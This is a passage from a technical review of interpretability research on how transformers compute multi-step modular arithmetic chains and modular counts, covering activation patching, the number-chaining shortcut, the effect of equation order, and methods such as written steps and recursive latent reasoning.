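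If the numbers run from 0 to 22, there are about 76 billion possible five-step templates, so a network cannot solve new ones by recalling whole problems from training. The filter on opening steps also prevents it from relying on memorized answers to the first few steps. For example, if the training set contains f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f, then a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5 cannot be a test problem, because a network that had memorized the answer to the training problem would need only one more addition.

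Plus and minus were equally likely, and the variable was equally likely to come before or after the sign. As a result, a quarter of the later steps had a variable subtrahend, which is a variable that is subtracted, like a in d = 5 − a.

### Accuracy on new chains

The network solved 100 percent of new problems with up to five steps, 99 percent of those with six, and nearly 90 percent of those with seven. Guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time. Since the training data contained no chains of six or seven steps, Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a skill rather than memorized answers.

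These scores rule out the shortcut of combining the numbers with their signs regardless of order, as if 5 − a were a − 5. Because of the variable subtrahends, that shortcut would solve only about a third of the five-step problems and a fifth of the seven-step ones. The network's accuracy on seven-step problems also hardly changed with the number of variable subtrahends. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), obscures this finding by describing the shortcut as one that works for fixed templates and fails when the order of the equations is random. Lin and colleagues found the shortcut in a different network, which they had trained on shuffled equations.

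A more careful shortcut would be right every time. A network could collect all the numbers, work out their signs and add everything at the end. Each number's sign flips once for every later step that subtracts the variable containing it. For a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, this gives c = 1 + 5 − 1 − 4 = 1 without ever computing d. The network would be as accurate as one working step by step, so Lin and colleagues had to look inside the network to tell which method it used.

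Neither method explains by itself why accuracy fell at seven steps. The network may have had too few layers, since Pan and colleagues review several studies in which the number of steps a transformer could carry out internally depended on its number of layers. But seven-step problems are also less like the training data than six-step ones, and Lin and colleagues did not vary the number of layers in the ordered network to separate the two explanations.

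### Following one changed number

The main tool was activation patching, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the clean problem is a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, the corrupted one might begin with a = 6 + 4 instead. Lin and colleagues expressed the result as a patching effect, the share of the right answer's logit that the patch removes:

PE = (logit_clean(r) − logit_patched(r)) / logit_clean(r)

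Here r is the correct answer to the original problem. If the patch leaves r's logit at 20, the effect is 0; if the logit falls from 20 to 5, the effect is 0.75. Lin and colleagues ran these tests on 100 randomly chosen problems.

Adding the same amount to all the logits would change the patching effect under this formula, even though the network's predictions would stay the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend a measure that avoids this problem, the difference between the logits of the original answer and the corrupted one. Lin and colleagues tried this measure and saw the same overall pattern. They kept the simpler formula because one of their tests compares problems with the same answer, where the difference is always zero.

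The researchers first overwrote the vector at one layer and one token, which had little effect. They suspect this is because the network sends the same information along several routes. They therefore switched to 2 × 2 windows, which cover two neighboring layers and two neighboring tokens. This follows Zhang and Nanda's advice to try single layers first and use windows only if the effects are small.

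In experiments on factual recall, however, Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of several layers together typically produced a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. A strong effect therefore shows that the window as a whole matters, but not which of its four vectors does. Lin and colleagues found that smaller windows gave fainter maps with much the same shape, so the general pattern does not depend on window size.

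Changing only the first number of a six-step problem produced a diagonal pattern, in which the strong effects appeared at the end of each step and in deeper layers for later steps. Changing the first plus or minus sign produced a similar pattern. One would expect this if the network finishes a step, stores the result at the end of that step, and uses it for the next step in slightly deeper layers.

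Other transformers have solved comparable tasks differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. They predicted what patching would show if a model updated the arrangement once per layer, and found no sign of it. The models merged neighboring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes far fewer layers. This method would also work for chains of additions and subtractions, because d = 5 − a and c = 1 + d can be merged into c = 6 − a before the value of a is known.

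The diagonal doesn't show whether the activations along it are sufficient for the right answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests only whether the originals are necessary. The diagonal also shows the route by which the first number affects the answer, but not whether the activations along it carry a finished result or the number itself.

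### Two histories with the same result

To find out what the activations contain, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps in two ways. One kind of change preserved the result of the second step, and the other kind did not. Their example has three steps:

| Version | Equations | a | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Same d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, c = 1 + d | 5 | 15 | 16 |
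| Different d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, c = 1 + d | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the network works step by step, and we patch activations from the second version into a run on the first. At the end of step one, the patch replaces 10 with 5. The original second equation then gives d = 5 + 5 = 10, and the final answer becomes 11 instead of 16. At the end of step two, the patch replaces d = 15 with the same value, so the answer should not change. A patch from the third version at that point replaces 15 with 9 and changes the answer to 10.

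The results fit this prediction. When the edits changed the result of step two, the strong effects continued along the diagonal, but when the edits preserved that result, the effects faded in the region where the diagonal passes from step two to step three. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the region stores information about the intermediate result.

The test is strong evidence against the idea that the network keeps each number at its own position and combines them all at the end. In such a network, a patch that reached only one of the changed numbers would change the total. If it replaced the 5 in step two with 10 but left the 6 in step one unchanged, the final answer would be 21.

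The test cannot exclude the possibility that a single region holds 4, 6 and 5 as separate numbers, not yet added up. In that case, replacing them with 4, 1 and 10 would also leave the answer at 16. The fading effect therefore shows that everything the later steps need from the first two steps passes through one region, but not that the network has already reduced it to the single value 15. A probe or the logit lens could check for that value directly, but Lin and colleagues relied on interventions. A single running value is still the simpler explanation, because a list of separate numbers would have to grow with every step, and a network that depended on one would have no obvious way to handle chains longer than those in training.

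They also patched the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs separately. Attention mattered most in the middle layers, and the MLPs mattered most in the early and final ones. They tentatively suggest that the early MLPs strengthen the information about numbers and signs, attention carries the intermediate results from step to step, and the last MLPs raise the score of the correct answer. They did not work out how the network performs each addition, so it is unknown whether it uses rotations like the networks trained on single sums.

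### How far back the network has to look

In another test, without patching, Lin and colleagues limited how far back each token could attend, from 1 token (only itself) to 10, and measured accuracy on five-step problems. A step such as "d=a+5," takes up six tokens, including the comma. With a window of six, the network completely lost its ability to solve the problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once the window was large enough to include the result of the previous step.

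Lin and colleagues describe the six-token window as confining attention to the current step, which is strictly true only for the step's last token. The first token can still attend to five tokens in the previous step, and a later layer could pass that information to the end of the current one. The network failed anyway, so it evidently did not use this route. The most likely explanation is that the end of each step attends directly to the end of the previous step, six tokens back, which requires a window of seven.

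The recovery is more informative than the failure, since a network might fail only because its attention was never cut off in training. A network that succeeds with a narrow window cannot depend on direct attention to anything outside it. Even the widest window tested, 10 tokens, did not reach two full steps back, so a final token that collected all the numbers by direct attention would miss most of them. The merging method of Li and colleagues would also fail, because joining two pairs of steps requires reaching back 12 tokens. Together with the diagonal, this is good evidence that the ordered network passes its results from each step to the next.

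### Equations whose letters do not matter

In ordered data, the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous equation. The network can solve every problem by combining the latest result with the new number, as if the equations read "4 + 6, then that plus 5, then 1 plus that." It must distinguish whether the variable comes before or after a minus sign, but it doesn't need the variable's name. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no need to track the variables." The format makes the rule especially easy to learn, because the latest result always ends six tokens back and rotary embeddings encode distance directly.

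Changing the last equation of the example from c = 1 + d to c = 1 + a would test for this. A network that looks up names would output 11, since a is 10, while one that always uses the latest result would still output 16. Lin and colleagues report no such test, and they did not try the ordered network on shuffled equations.

The reference procedure for these chains is to find the value that belongs to a name and then do the arithmetic with it. There is evidence that the network does the arithmetic step by step, and correctly handles steps that subtract a variable, but no evidence that it looks up names. Its rule is a shortcut by the definition used here, even though the network computes the intermediate results. The rule gives the right answer for any chain given in order, although the network applies it less reliably at seven steps. It would give wrong answers wherever the needed variable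 is not the latest one.

Transformers can learn to use variable names when the data require it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, with addition modulo 59. They inserted blank tokens at random so that the network could not rely on fixed positions. In the first layer, each assigned number receives the name in front of it. In the second, the final token attends to the number whose name matches the one in the sum, and an MLP then adds the two numbers. The network correctly answered 99.6 percent of test problems in which a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training. But these problems assign every variable a number directly, so they contain no chains.

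*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied chains of variable assignments without arithmetic. The network had 12 layers and rotary embeddings, like that of Lin and colleagues. It read 16 assignments, such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, and had to give the value of one variable, which could be up to four links away from its number. Other assignments formed irrelevant chains, so answering with the latest value would often be wrong.

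For a long stretch of training, the network used another shortcut. It answered with the number in the first or second line and was right 56 percent of the time. Its accuracy later rose above 99.9 percent. Patching showed that the number usually moved along the chain of names, though the finished network still used a direct route for some programs with the answer in the first line. Wu and colleagues thus show that 12 layers are enough to follow names through several links, at least without arithmetic. Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in their own chains to make the names matter, but the network they trained that way did not learn to follow the names reliably.

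## The same chains in shuffled order

Lin and colleagues trained another network on the same kinds of chains, but with the equations in random order. It solved every new two-step problem but fewer than half of the five-step ones. Almost all of its errors on four- and five-step problems were on those where some equation subtracts a variable. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network adds up the numbers it sees instead of following the variables. This explanation fits the longer problems well, but the shorter ones and the larger networks much less well.

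### Accuracy after shuffling

The new network had the same design as the one trained on ordered chains, and its training problems had the same lengths. Each template appeared in up to five random orders, for about 850,000 training examples. A typical problem is c = 4 + b, a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, with c as the unknown. The ordered network's rule, which combines each new number with the latest result, fails here because the equation for c comes before b is known. To follow the reference procedure, a network has to work out from the variable names that a comes first, then b, then c.

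Lin and colleagues tested the network on new problems in three orders:

| Length | Forward order | Reversed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 steps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 steps | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 steps | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 6 steps | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The forward order helped very little, although the ordered network had solved all such problems with up to five steps. The number of variable subtrahends mattered far more. These are the accuracies in the forward order, with 100 problems per entry:

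| Length | 0 variable subtrahends | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 4 steps | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.12 | – |
| 5 steps | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On five-step problems with two or more variable subtrahends, the network did no better than chance. In the other two orders, a single variable subtrahend lowered five-step accuracy to about 10 percent.

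### Adding up the visible numbers

If no equation subtracts a variable, a network can compute the answer without using the variable names. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, the answer is c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, and the numbers can be added in any order. Lin and colleagues propose that the network learned this shortcut, which they describe as chaining the numbers directly.

The shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a. With a = 8, b is 3 − 8 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, so c is 4 + 18 = 22. A network that computed a − 3 instead would still output 9.

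Lin and colleagues describe the mistake in two different ways. A diagram in their published paper shows m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22. The correct answer is 22, but the diagram gives the shortcut's answer as 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23. Each number keeps the sign in front of it, so the 11 counts as positive. Applied to a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b, this version gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 instead of 9. In both versions, the network fails to subtract the 6 and the 2 that make up a.

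The exact rule, which flips the signs of such numbers, can be written as:

answer = Σ (−1)^(f_i) · s_i · n_i (mod 23)

Here n_i is a number in the problem, s_i is the sign in front of it (+1 or −1), and f_i counts the later steps that subtract the variable containing it. In the example, f_i is 1 for the 6 and the 2, and 0 for the 3 and the 4, so the answer is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. Number chaining amounts to setting every f_i to zero.

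"Later" refers to the order of calculation. When the equations are shuffled, a network can recover that order only from the names. This makes the exact rule much harder to apply than number chaining, which works the same way in any order, so Lin and colleagues take the small effect of test order as further support for their explanation.

### How well chaining predicts the errors

When only one variable is subtracted, chaining with the visible signs gives an answer that is off by twice that variable's value. In the example, 15 and −1 differ by 16, which is twice 8. The chained answer is therefore right only if the variable is 0, or about one time in 23. The version that treats 3 − a as a − 3 is right only if a is 3, which is equally rare. A network that only chained would solve every problem in which no variable is subtracted and about 4 percent of the others.

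Each step after the first has a variable subtrahend with probability 1/4, so 0.75^(n − 1) of n-step problems have none. Including lucky hits, a network that relied only on chaining would solve about 76, 58, 45, 35 and 27 percent of problems with two to six steps. The real network solved 100, 87, 57, 43 and 23 percent in the forward order.

The agreement is fairly good at five and six steps but poor at two and three. A quarter of the two-step problems subtract a variable, and the network solved those too. It could not have memorized them all, because the training set contained only about a quarter of the possible two-step templates. Even at five steps, its 20 percent accuracy on problems that subtract one variable is well above chance. The network evidently learned to handle subtracted variables in short problems but rarely did so in longer ones, where its results look much more like number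 chaining.

Low accuracy alone cannot prove that the network chains. On an adversarial split where the chained answer is always wrong, pure chaining would score 0 percent and guessing about 4 percent, a difference that is hard to detect with 100 problems. The best test would be to check which wrong answers the network gives. If it chains, most of its errors should equal the chained value, such as 15 or 9 in the example, while guesses would be spread over all the wrong residues. Lin and colleagues report only how often the network was right, so their paper lacks this direct evidence for their explanation.

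### Rare types of problem

Rarity in training cannot explain why the network solved only 20 percent of the five-step problems with one variable subtrahend in the forward order, because that type is the most common. About 32 percent of five-step problems have no variable subtrahend, 42 percent have one, 21 percent have two, 5 percent have three and 0.4 percent have four. Rarity also did not hinder the ordered network, which trained on the same mixture and did almost equally well however many variables it had to subtract.

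Rarity is a more plausible explanation for problems with four variable subtrahends. They make up one in 256 five-step problems, so only about 100 of the 25,000 five-step training templates would be of this type. Lin and colleagues ran further experiments with larger networks and more data, which help to assess this possibility. For five-step problems in random order, the accuracies were:

| Network and training data | 0 variable subtrahends | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
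|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

"Pretrained" means the network learned from ordinary text before it trained on the chains. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and Lin and colleagues gave it rotary embeddings. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a more recent language model with about 1.5 billion weights.

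The expected number of training templates with four variable subtrahends rises from about 100 to about 200, then to nearly 2,000, across the three GPT-2 Medium runs. Accuracy on these problems rises from 8 to 26 to 44 percent, as one would expect if the network had seen too few of them. In its largest run, GPT-2 Medium also solved at least 95 percent of problems with one or two variable subtrahends, while pure chaining would solve about 4 percent. Lin and colleagues therefore go too far for these networks in concluding that the network still cannot genuinely track variables, so more data does not cure the underlying flaw.

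The forward order provides more evidence against pure chaining. The pretrained GPT-2 Medium with the original number of templates scored 1.00, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 on problems with zero to three variable subtrahends, then 0.05 on problems with four. Number chaining would have failed with just one variable subtrahend. The sudden drop looks more like an effect of rarity, since problems with three make up 5 percent of five-step problems and those with four make up only 0.4 percent.

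Rarity doesn't explain everything either. When Lin and colleagues reversed the equations, the same network's accuracy with three variable subtrahends fell from 97 percent to 6 percent. The training orders were random, so forward problems were no more common than reversed ones. Neither number chaining nor the frequency of each type predicts this difference.

Qwen2.5-1.5B did better when the equations were in reverse order, solving 69 percent of problems with four variable subtrahends, compared with 40 percent in forward order. One possible reason is that the exact rule becomes simple in reverse, requiring only a running total and a running sign. Given c = 4 + b, b = 3 − a, a = 6 + 2, a network can start with 4, add 3 to get 7, switch to a negative sign for everything that follows, and subtract 8. Nobody has shown that Qwen2.5-1.5B does this, and the reversed order did not help GPT-2 Medium.

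Model size alone made little difference. Without pretraining, going from 12 to 24 layers did not improve accuracy. Among pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, test loss fell from the smallest to the next size and then leveled off. Adding every possible order of every template to the training set, for 7.6 million examples, led to rapid overfitting. Training on equal numbers of problems with zero, one, two, three and four variable subtrahends would better separate the effect of rarity from that of chaining.

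### What the patching evidence covers

Lin and colleagues also used activation patching, which had shown results passing from step to step in the ordered network. The shuffled network trained from scratch was too inaccurate for this, so they used the pretrained GPT-2 Medium. They limited most of the analysis to three-step problems because GPT-2 Medium had not fully learned the longer ones. Overwriting a single vector had a clear effect here, so they did not need the 2 × 2 windows.

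The researchers changed the first number in a problem and compared four forms of equation: number + variable, variable + number, variable − number and number − variable. With the first three forms, only the positions of the numbers and the output noticeably affected the answer. With number − variable, the position of the variable's name also mattered. They found a similar difference in four-step problems where only the second equation varied.

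This fits the idea that the network combines the numbers directly when it can. It also suggests that the network uses another method when it has to subtract a variable, because it then uses information at the variable's position, which a pure chainer would have no reason to do. This evidence comes from short problems that the network mostly solves, so it cannot show what the smaller network does when it fails at five steps.

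### Whether the network has too few layers

A transformer might also fail because it has too few layers to follow the names. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies chains of symbols without arithmetic and predicts how far a network with a given number of layers can follow them. The order of the facts matters because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. A three-layer transformer solved three-step problems perfectly, as predicted. It could solve four-step problems only when the facts came in certain orders, and its overall accuracy on them was 46.1 percent. On five-step problems, its accuracy was 25.1 percent.

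This could help explain why GPT-2 Medium is sensitive to the order of the equations. But it is unlikely to be the main reason the smaller network failed, because doubling its layers did not help. Wu and colleagues' 12-layer network learned to follow names, though without arithmetic, which suggests that the smaller network failed because of its training on shuffled sums rather than its number of layers.

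Number chaining may itself be part of the problem. It solves many of the training examples without using the names, so it can reduce the loss early in training. The network then has to learn the harder rule from the remaining errors. This is only a possible explanation, because Lin and colleagues did not track the two methods during training.

### Large models that answer without written steps

In early 2025, Lin and colleagues tested four large language models on similar problems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models to give only the final answer, and excluded responses that contained written reasoning. All intermediate values lay between 0 and 22, so the models did not need to take remainders. The problems had three steps because the models did too badly on longer ones. For example, GPT-4o was right less than 35 percent of the time on four-step problems,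 even with only one variable subtrahend.

On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with no variable subtrahends to about 30 percent with two. It did better on nine-step problems with none than on three-step problems with two. The researchers saw the same decline when they turned the equations into sentences about people's apples, so the wording was not the cause. With these sentences in forward order, GPT-4o scored 94, 47 and 28 percent with zero, one and two variable subtrahends, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98, 79 and 35 percent.

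These results resemble those of the small shuffled network, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the large models probably rely on the same kind of shortcut. But they did not examine the models' activations, and the companies had not disclosed the training data. Sentence order also affected accuracy more than number chaining would predict. With two variable subtrahends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 35 percent in the forward order and 5 percent in reverse. The tests establish that subtracting a variable was hard for models of that generation when they had to answer at once, but they don't show how the models arrived at their answers.

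*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps models can carry out without writing them down, on a task where partial shortcuts do not help. It uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from one central point. Given the connections and the end point of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch. It cannot identify the right branch from the center, so it has to trace the connections between the end point and the center.

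Small transformers that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch learned to do this for up to three internal steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its hidden reasoning turned off and a few examples in the prompt. A model counted as reaching a given number of steps if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which does not require solving the problems reliably.

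When Xu and colleagues trained large models on graphs that required six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing. But large models trained on five-step graphs could solve some graphs that required up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. They conclude that the main difficulty is discovering a multi-step method from final answers alone, since a network can build on a method that already works for fewer steps.

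The shuffled chains show that training on a mixture of lengths is not always enough. Lin and colleagues' training data included easier problems, with one to four steps, but the 12-layer network that solved two-step problems still failed on five-step ones. An important difference between the two tasks is that number chaining gives the right answer to many shuffled sums, whereas on a star graph a method that stops halfway is no better than guessing.

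### Writing down the intermediate results

The simplest remedy is to train a network to write out each intermediate value. For a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, and c = 4 + b, it would write 8, then 18, then 22. Each step then requires one operation, and the network can read earlier results from its own output. Xu and colleagues found that models trained to write out the path through a star graph could handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

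Writing out only part of the calculation may not be enough. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained a three-layer transformer on expressions modulo 11 with numbers, operators and parentheses. In one experiment, each expression required 20 operations in a prescribed order, and they trained separate networks to write only the first L steps. When L was small, the networks did badly on their own. Accuracy increased with L and jumped between L = 18 and L = 19.

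That jump is surprisingly late. If a network goes straight from its last written step to the answer, it has to perform two operations at once when L is 18 but only one when L is 19. The result suggests that even two unwritten operations were hard for this small network. Gai and colleagues also tested the networks with an outside program that sampled 16 candidates for each next step and kept one that an oracle recognized as correct. Accuracy then stayed high for every L, but it reflects the oracle's help as well as the networks' own ability.

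Networks can also learn written steps that are too coarse. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained language models on chains of addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, with irrelevant variables mixed in. They compared three ways of writing the solution. An explicit solution contains every operation and value. A composed solution merges several operations into one step, such as b = 3 − (6 + 2) = 18, and leaves out the intermediate values. An implicit solution skips some operations.

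The models trained on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and were tested on new ones with 32 to 104. In models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, larger steps required more training to reach the same accuracy. Repeating a small training set helped with composed solutions but hurt with implicit ones. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models were more likely to memorize implicit solutions or adapt too closely to particular lengths.

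Models trained on steps of two operations could solve long problems with an even number of operations, but their accuracy stayed near the chance level of 4 percent when the number was odd. They had learned to perform operations in pairs and could not perform the single one left over. This shortcut worked on all the training data because every problem's length was a multiple of eight.

Matsutani and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations. The models generated their own solutions and were rewarded for correct final answers, without being shown any single-operation steps. Afterward, they could solve many problems with an odd number of operations from 25 to 103. Changes in the length of their responses suggest that they had begun to split the pairs. Solutions whose written steps ran consistently forward or backward generalized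 to longer problems, while those that grouped the steps hierarchically did not.

### Training the internal steps directly

Even fully written solutions do not guarantee that a model will handle much larger problems. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on networks of equations modulo 23, again with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each equation could use several earlier variables, unlike in a simple chain, so the latest result was often not the one needed. The training problems had up to 32 variables and the test problems up to 128. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if every variable was right.

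Transformers that had to give all the values at once failed on everything but small problems, even within the training range. Transformers that wrote out each calculation were almost perfect up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 40. Altabaa and colleagues then changed both the network and its training in four ways:

- **Repeated passes.** The network applies the same block of layers again and again, with more passes for problems that have longer chains of dependence.
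- **Supervised intermediate values.** Training checks the values inside the network after each pass, not only at the end.
- **Discrete states.** After each pass, the network converts its activations into definite symbols and numbers, then turns these back into vectors for the next pass. This prevents small errors from building up.
- **Error correction.** During training, the researchers occasionally replace an intermediate value with a wrong one, so that the network learns to repair mistakes.

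One of their examples starts with x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₈₈ = 6 and x₁₁₅ = 14. The network should have these four values after the first pass. After the second, it should also have x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22 and x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈ = 8, and after the third x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ · x₉₁ = 176, which is 15 modulo 23. The training loss enforces this schedule:

loss = Σ_t Σ_{x: depth(x) ≤ t} ℓ(prediction for x after pass t, true value of x)

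The depth of a variable is the pass by which the network should be able to compute it, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

With all four changes, the network was nearly perfect at every size tested, including problems four times as large as any in training. A simpler version that made repeated passes without supervised intermediate values was only slightly better than an ordinary transformer. Adding the supervision and letting the number of passes grow with the problem raised accuracy above that of written solutions, though it still declined slowly on larger problems. Discrete states reduced that decline considerably, and error correction made the network even more robust.

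The researchers gave this network the correct intermediate values during training and set the number of passes according to the depth of the problem, so it did not discover the step-by-step method from final answers. But the method it learned does use the variable names. An analysis of its activations showed that the first layer of the repeated block retrieves the names of the variables in an equation, and the second uses those names to retrieve their values.

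## Counting first and reducing afterwards in long sequences

A modular counter takes a sequence of numbers, with no variable names, and gives the remainder of their sum. The numbers can be added in any order and reduced once at the end, whereas a network solving a shuffled chain of equations needs the variable names to find the order of calculation. Transformers seem to learn something close to this add-then-reduce method, which works very well on sequences like those in training but fails on totals that the network has rarely or never seen.

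### Two ways to keep a modular count

Suppose the task is the parity of the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The reference procedure keeps one residue and updates it at every token:

q_t = (q_{t−1} + x_t) mod n

Here x_t is the number at position t, and n is 2 for parity. Starting from 0, the residues are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The procedure only has to store one of n values at a time, but each update can't start until the previous one finishes. Recurrent neural networks suit this procedure because they read one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward.

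An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot make a thousand updates one after another. It can instead count the 1s, as in the light-switch problem. Equal attention weights give the average of the six bits, 4/6. The MLP can turn this average into a total of 4 and then into the residue 0, without using any of the earlier residues.

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut by its depth, the number of layers that have to run in sequence. They consider a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, each of which gives the correct state after every token of every sequence of that length. The family is a shortcut if its depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. This definition alone would admit a network that stores the answer to every possible sequence, which would take about 10³⁰ entries for sequences of 100 bits. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose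 width grows no faster than some fixed power of T.

### How few layers are enough

Their theorems cover all finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states where the current state and the next input determine the next state. A modular counter is a finite automaton whose states are the residues.

A depth of about log₂ T is always enough for a sequence of T tokens, because a transformer can merge neighboring inputs in pairs. Ten layers of merging can handle 1,000 tokens. The language models of Li and colleagues merged rearrangements of objects this way. Some of them first used parity, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, to rule out half of the possible arrangements.

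For many automata, the depth can stay constant however long the sequence is. Krohn and Rhodes published a theorem in 1965 showing that automata can be broken down into simple components. For automata called solvable, these components are modular counters and memory units that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can implement either component, so the total depth depends only on the number of states. Even an automaton with five states can be non-solvable, if its inputs can rearrange those states in every possible way. Constant depth is not enough for such automata unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, and Liu and colleagues expect that they are not.

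### A modular counter in one layer

The one-layer counter has a single attention head. If the head simply averaged the tokens read so far, three ones would give 3/5 at position 5 but 3/10 at position 10. Liu and colleagues avoid this with an extra token at the start that carries no number and absorbs part of the attention. The position vectors adjust its share so that every other token always has a weight of 1/(2T), where T is the full length. The head's output at position t is then

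s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t) / 2T.

With T = 20, a total of 7 gives 0.175 wherever it occurs.

The MLP has to turn s into a residue. For each possible total, four ReLU units form a bump that equals 1 near that total's value of s and 0 at every other total's value. The output layer multiplies each bump by the correct residue and adds the results. With modulus n there are at most nT totals, so 4nT units are enough. For 20 bits there are 21 totals, from 0 to 20, so the MLP requires 84 units.

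This MLP is a table of totals and contains no general rule for taking remainders. Its 21 entries cover more than a million inputs, so it is far smaller than a table of sequences. But a network that learns such a table must learn each entry from examples with that total, because the entry for 18 can't be worked out from the entries for 16 and 17.

### Totals that are rare in training

The counter is exact when someone sets all its weights by hand. A trained network may have only part of the table. If each of 20 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of exactly k ones is C(20, k)/2²⁰, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to place k ones among 20 positions. The middle totals dominate:

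| Number of ones | Share of sequences | Expected number in 100,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 49.7% | 49,700 |
| 15 to 17 | 2.0% | 2,050 |
| 18 or more | 0.02% | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

A network that gave the wrong answer for every sequence with 18 or more ones would still score 99.98 percent on held-out sequences of this kind. But if each bit were 1 with probability 0.9, the same network would fail on the 68 percent of sequences that had at least 18 ones.

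Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to connect their definition of a shortcut to the more familiar one. Counting is a valid way to compute parity if the network learns the counter fully. A partly learned counter depends on which totals were common in training, just as Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon classifier depended on where the shapes appeared. A network that tracks only the running residue avoids this problem, because both values of the residue are common in training.

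### How the trained transformers performed

Liu and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 tokens from 19 automata, to predict the automaton's state after every token. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on every automaton. Most runs were less accurate. On parity with two layers, for example, the best run reached 99.8 percent, but the median was 83.0 percent. Ordinary training can therefore find shallow solutions, but it often fails to find a good one.

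Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on sequences of 40 random bits, with ones and zeros equally likely. They then tested the models on unfamiliar sequences of the same length, varying the probability of a one from 5 to 95 percent. Accuracy dropped sharply as the probability moved away from 50 percent. At 95 percent, a sequence has 38 ones on average. When ones and zeros are equally likely, fewer than one sequence in a billion has 38 or more ones. The researchers used at most five million training sequences for any task, so the transformers had almost certainly never seen one like this. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy at every probability.

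When Liu and colleagues grouped the test sequences by number of ones, they found that the transformers did worse the further the number was from the usual 20. The transformers also did worse on low totals than on high ones, which a simple table of totals would not explain. The researchers suggest that the networks had linked totals to positions. In training, a low total usually occurs near the start of a sequence, but in these tests it could occur at the end. Adding a random offset to the positions during training considerably improved accuracy on low totals.

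These errors are good but indirect evidence for counting. The researchers found heads that spread their attention evenly, as a counter requires, but in networks trained on a different task, which was to track a position on a line with walls at both ends. They did not patch or ablate the parity networks, and they do not claim that these networks contain the counter from their proof.

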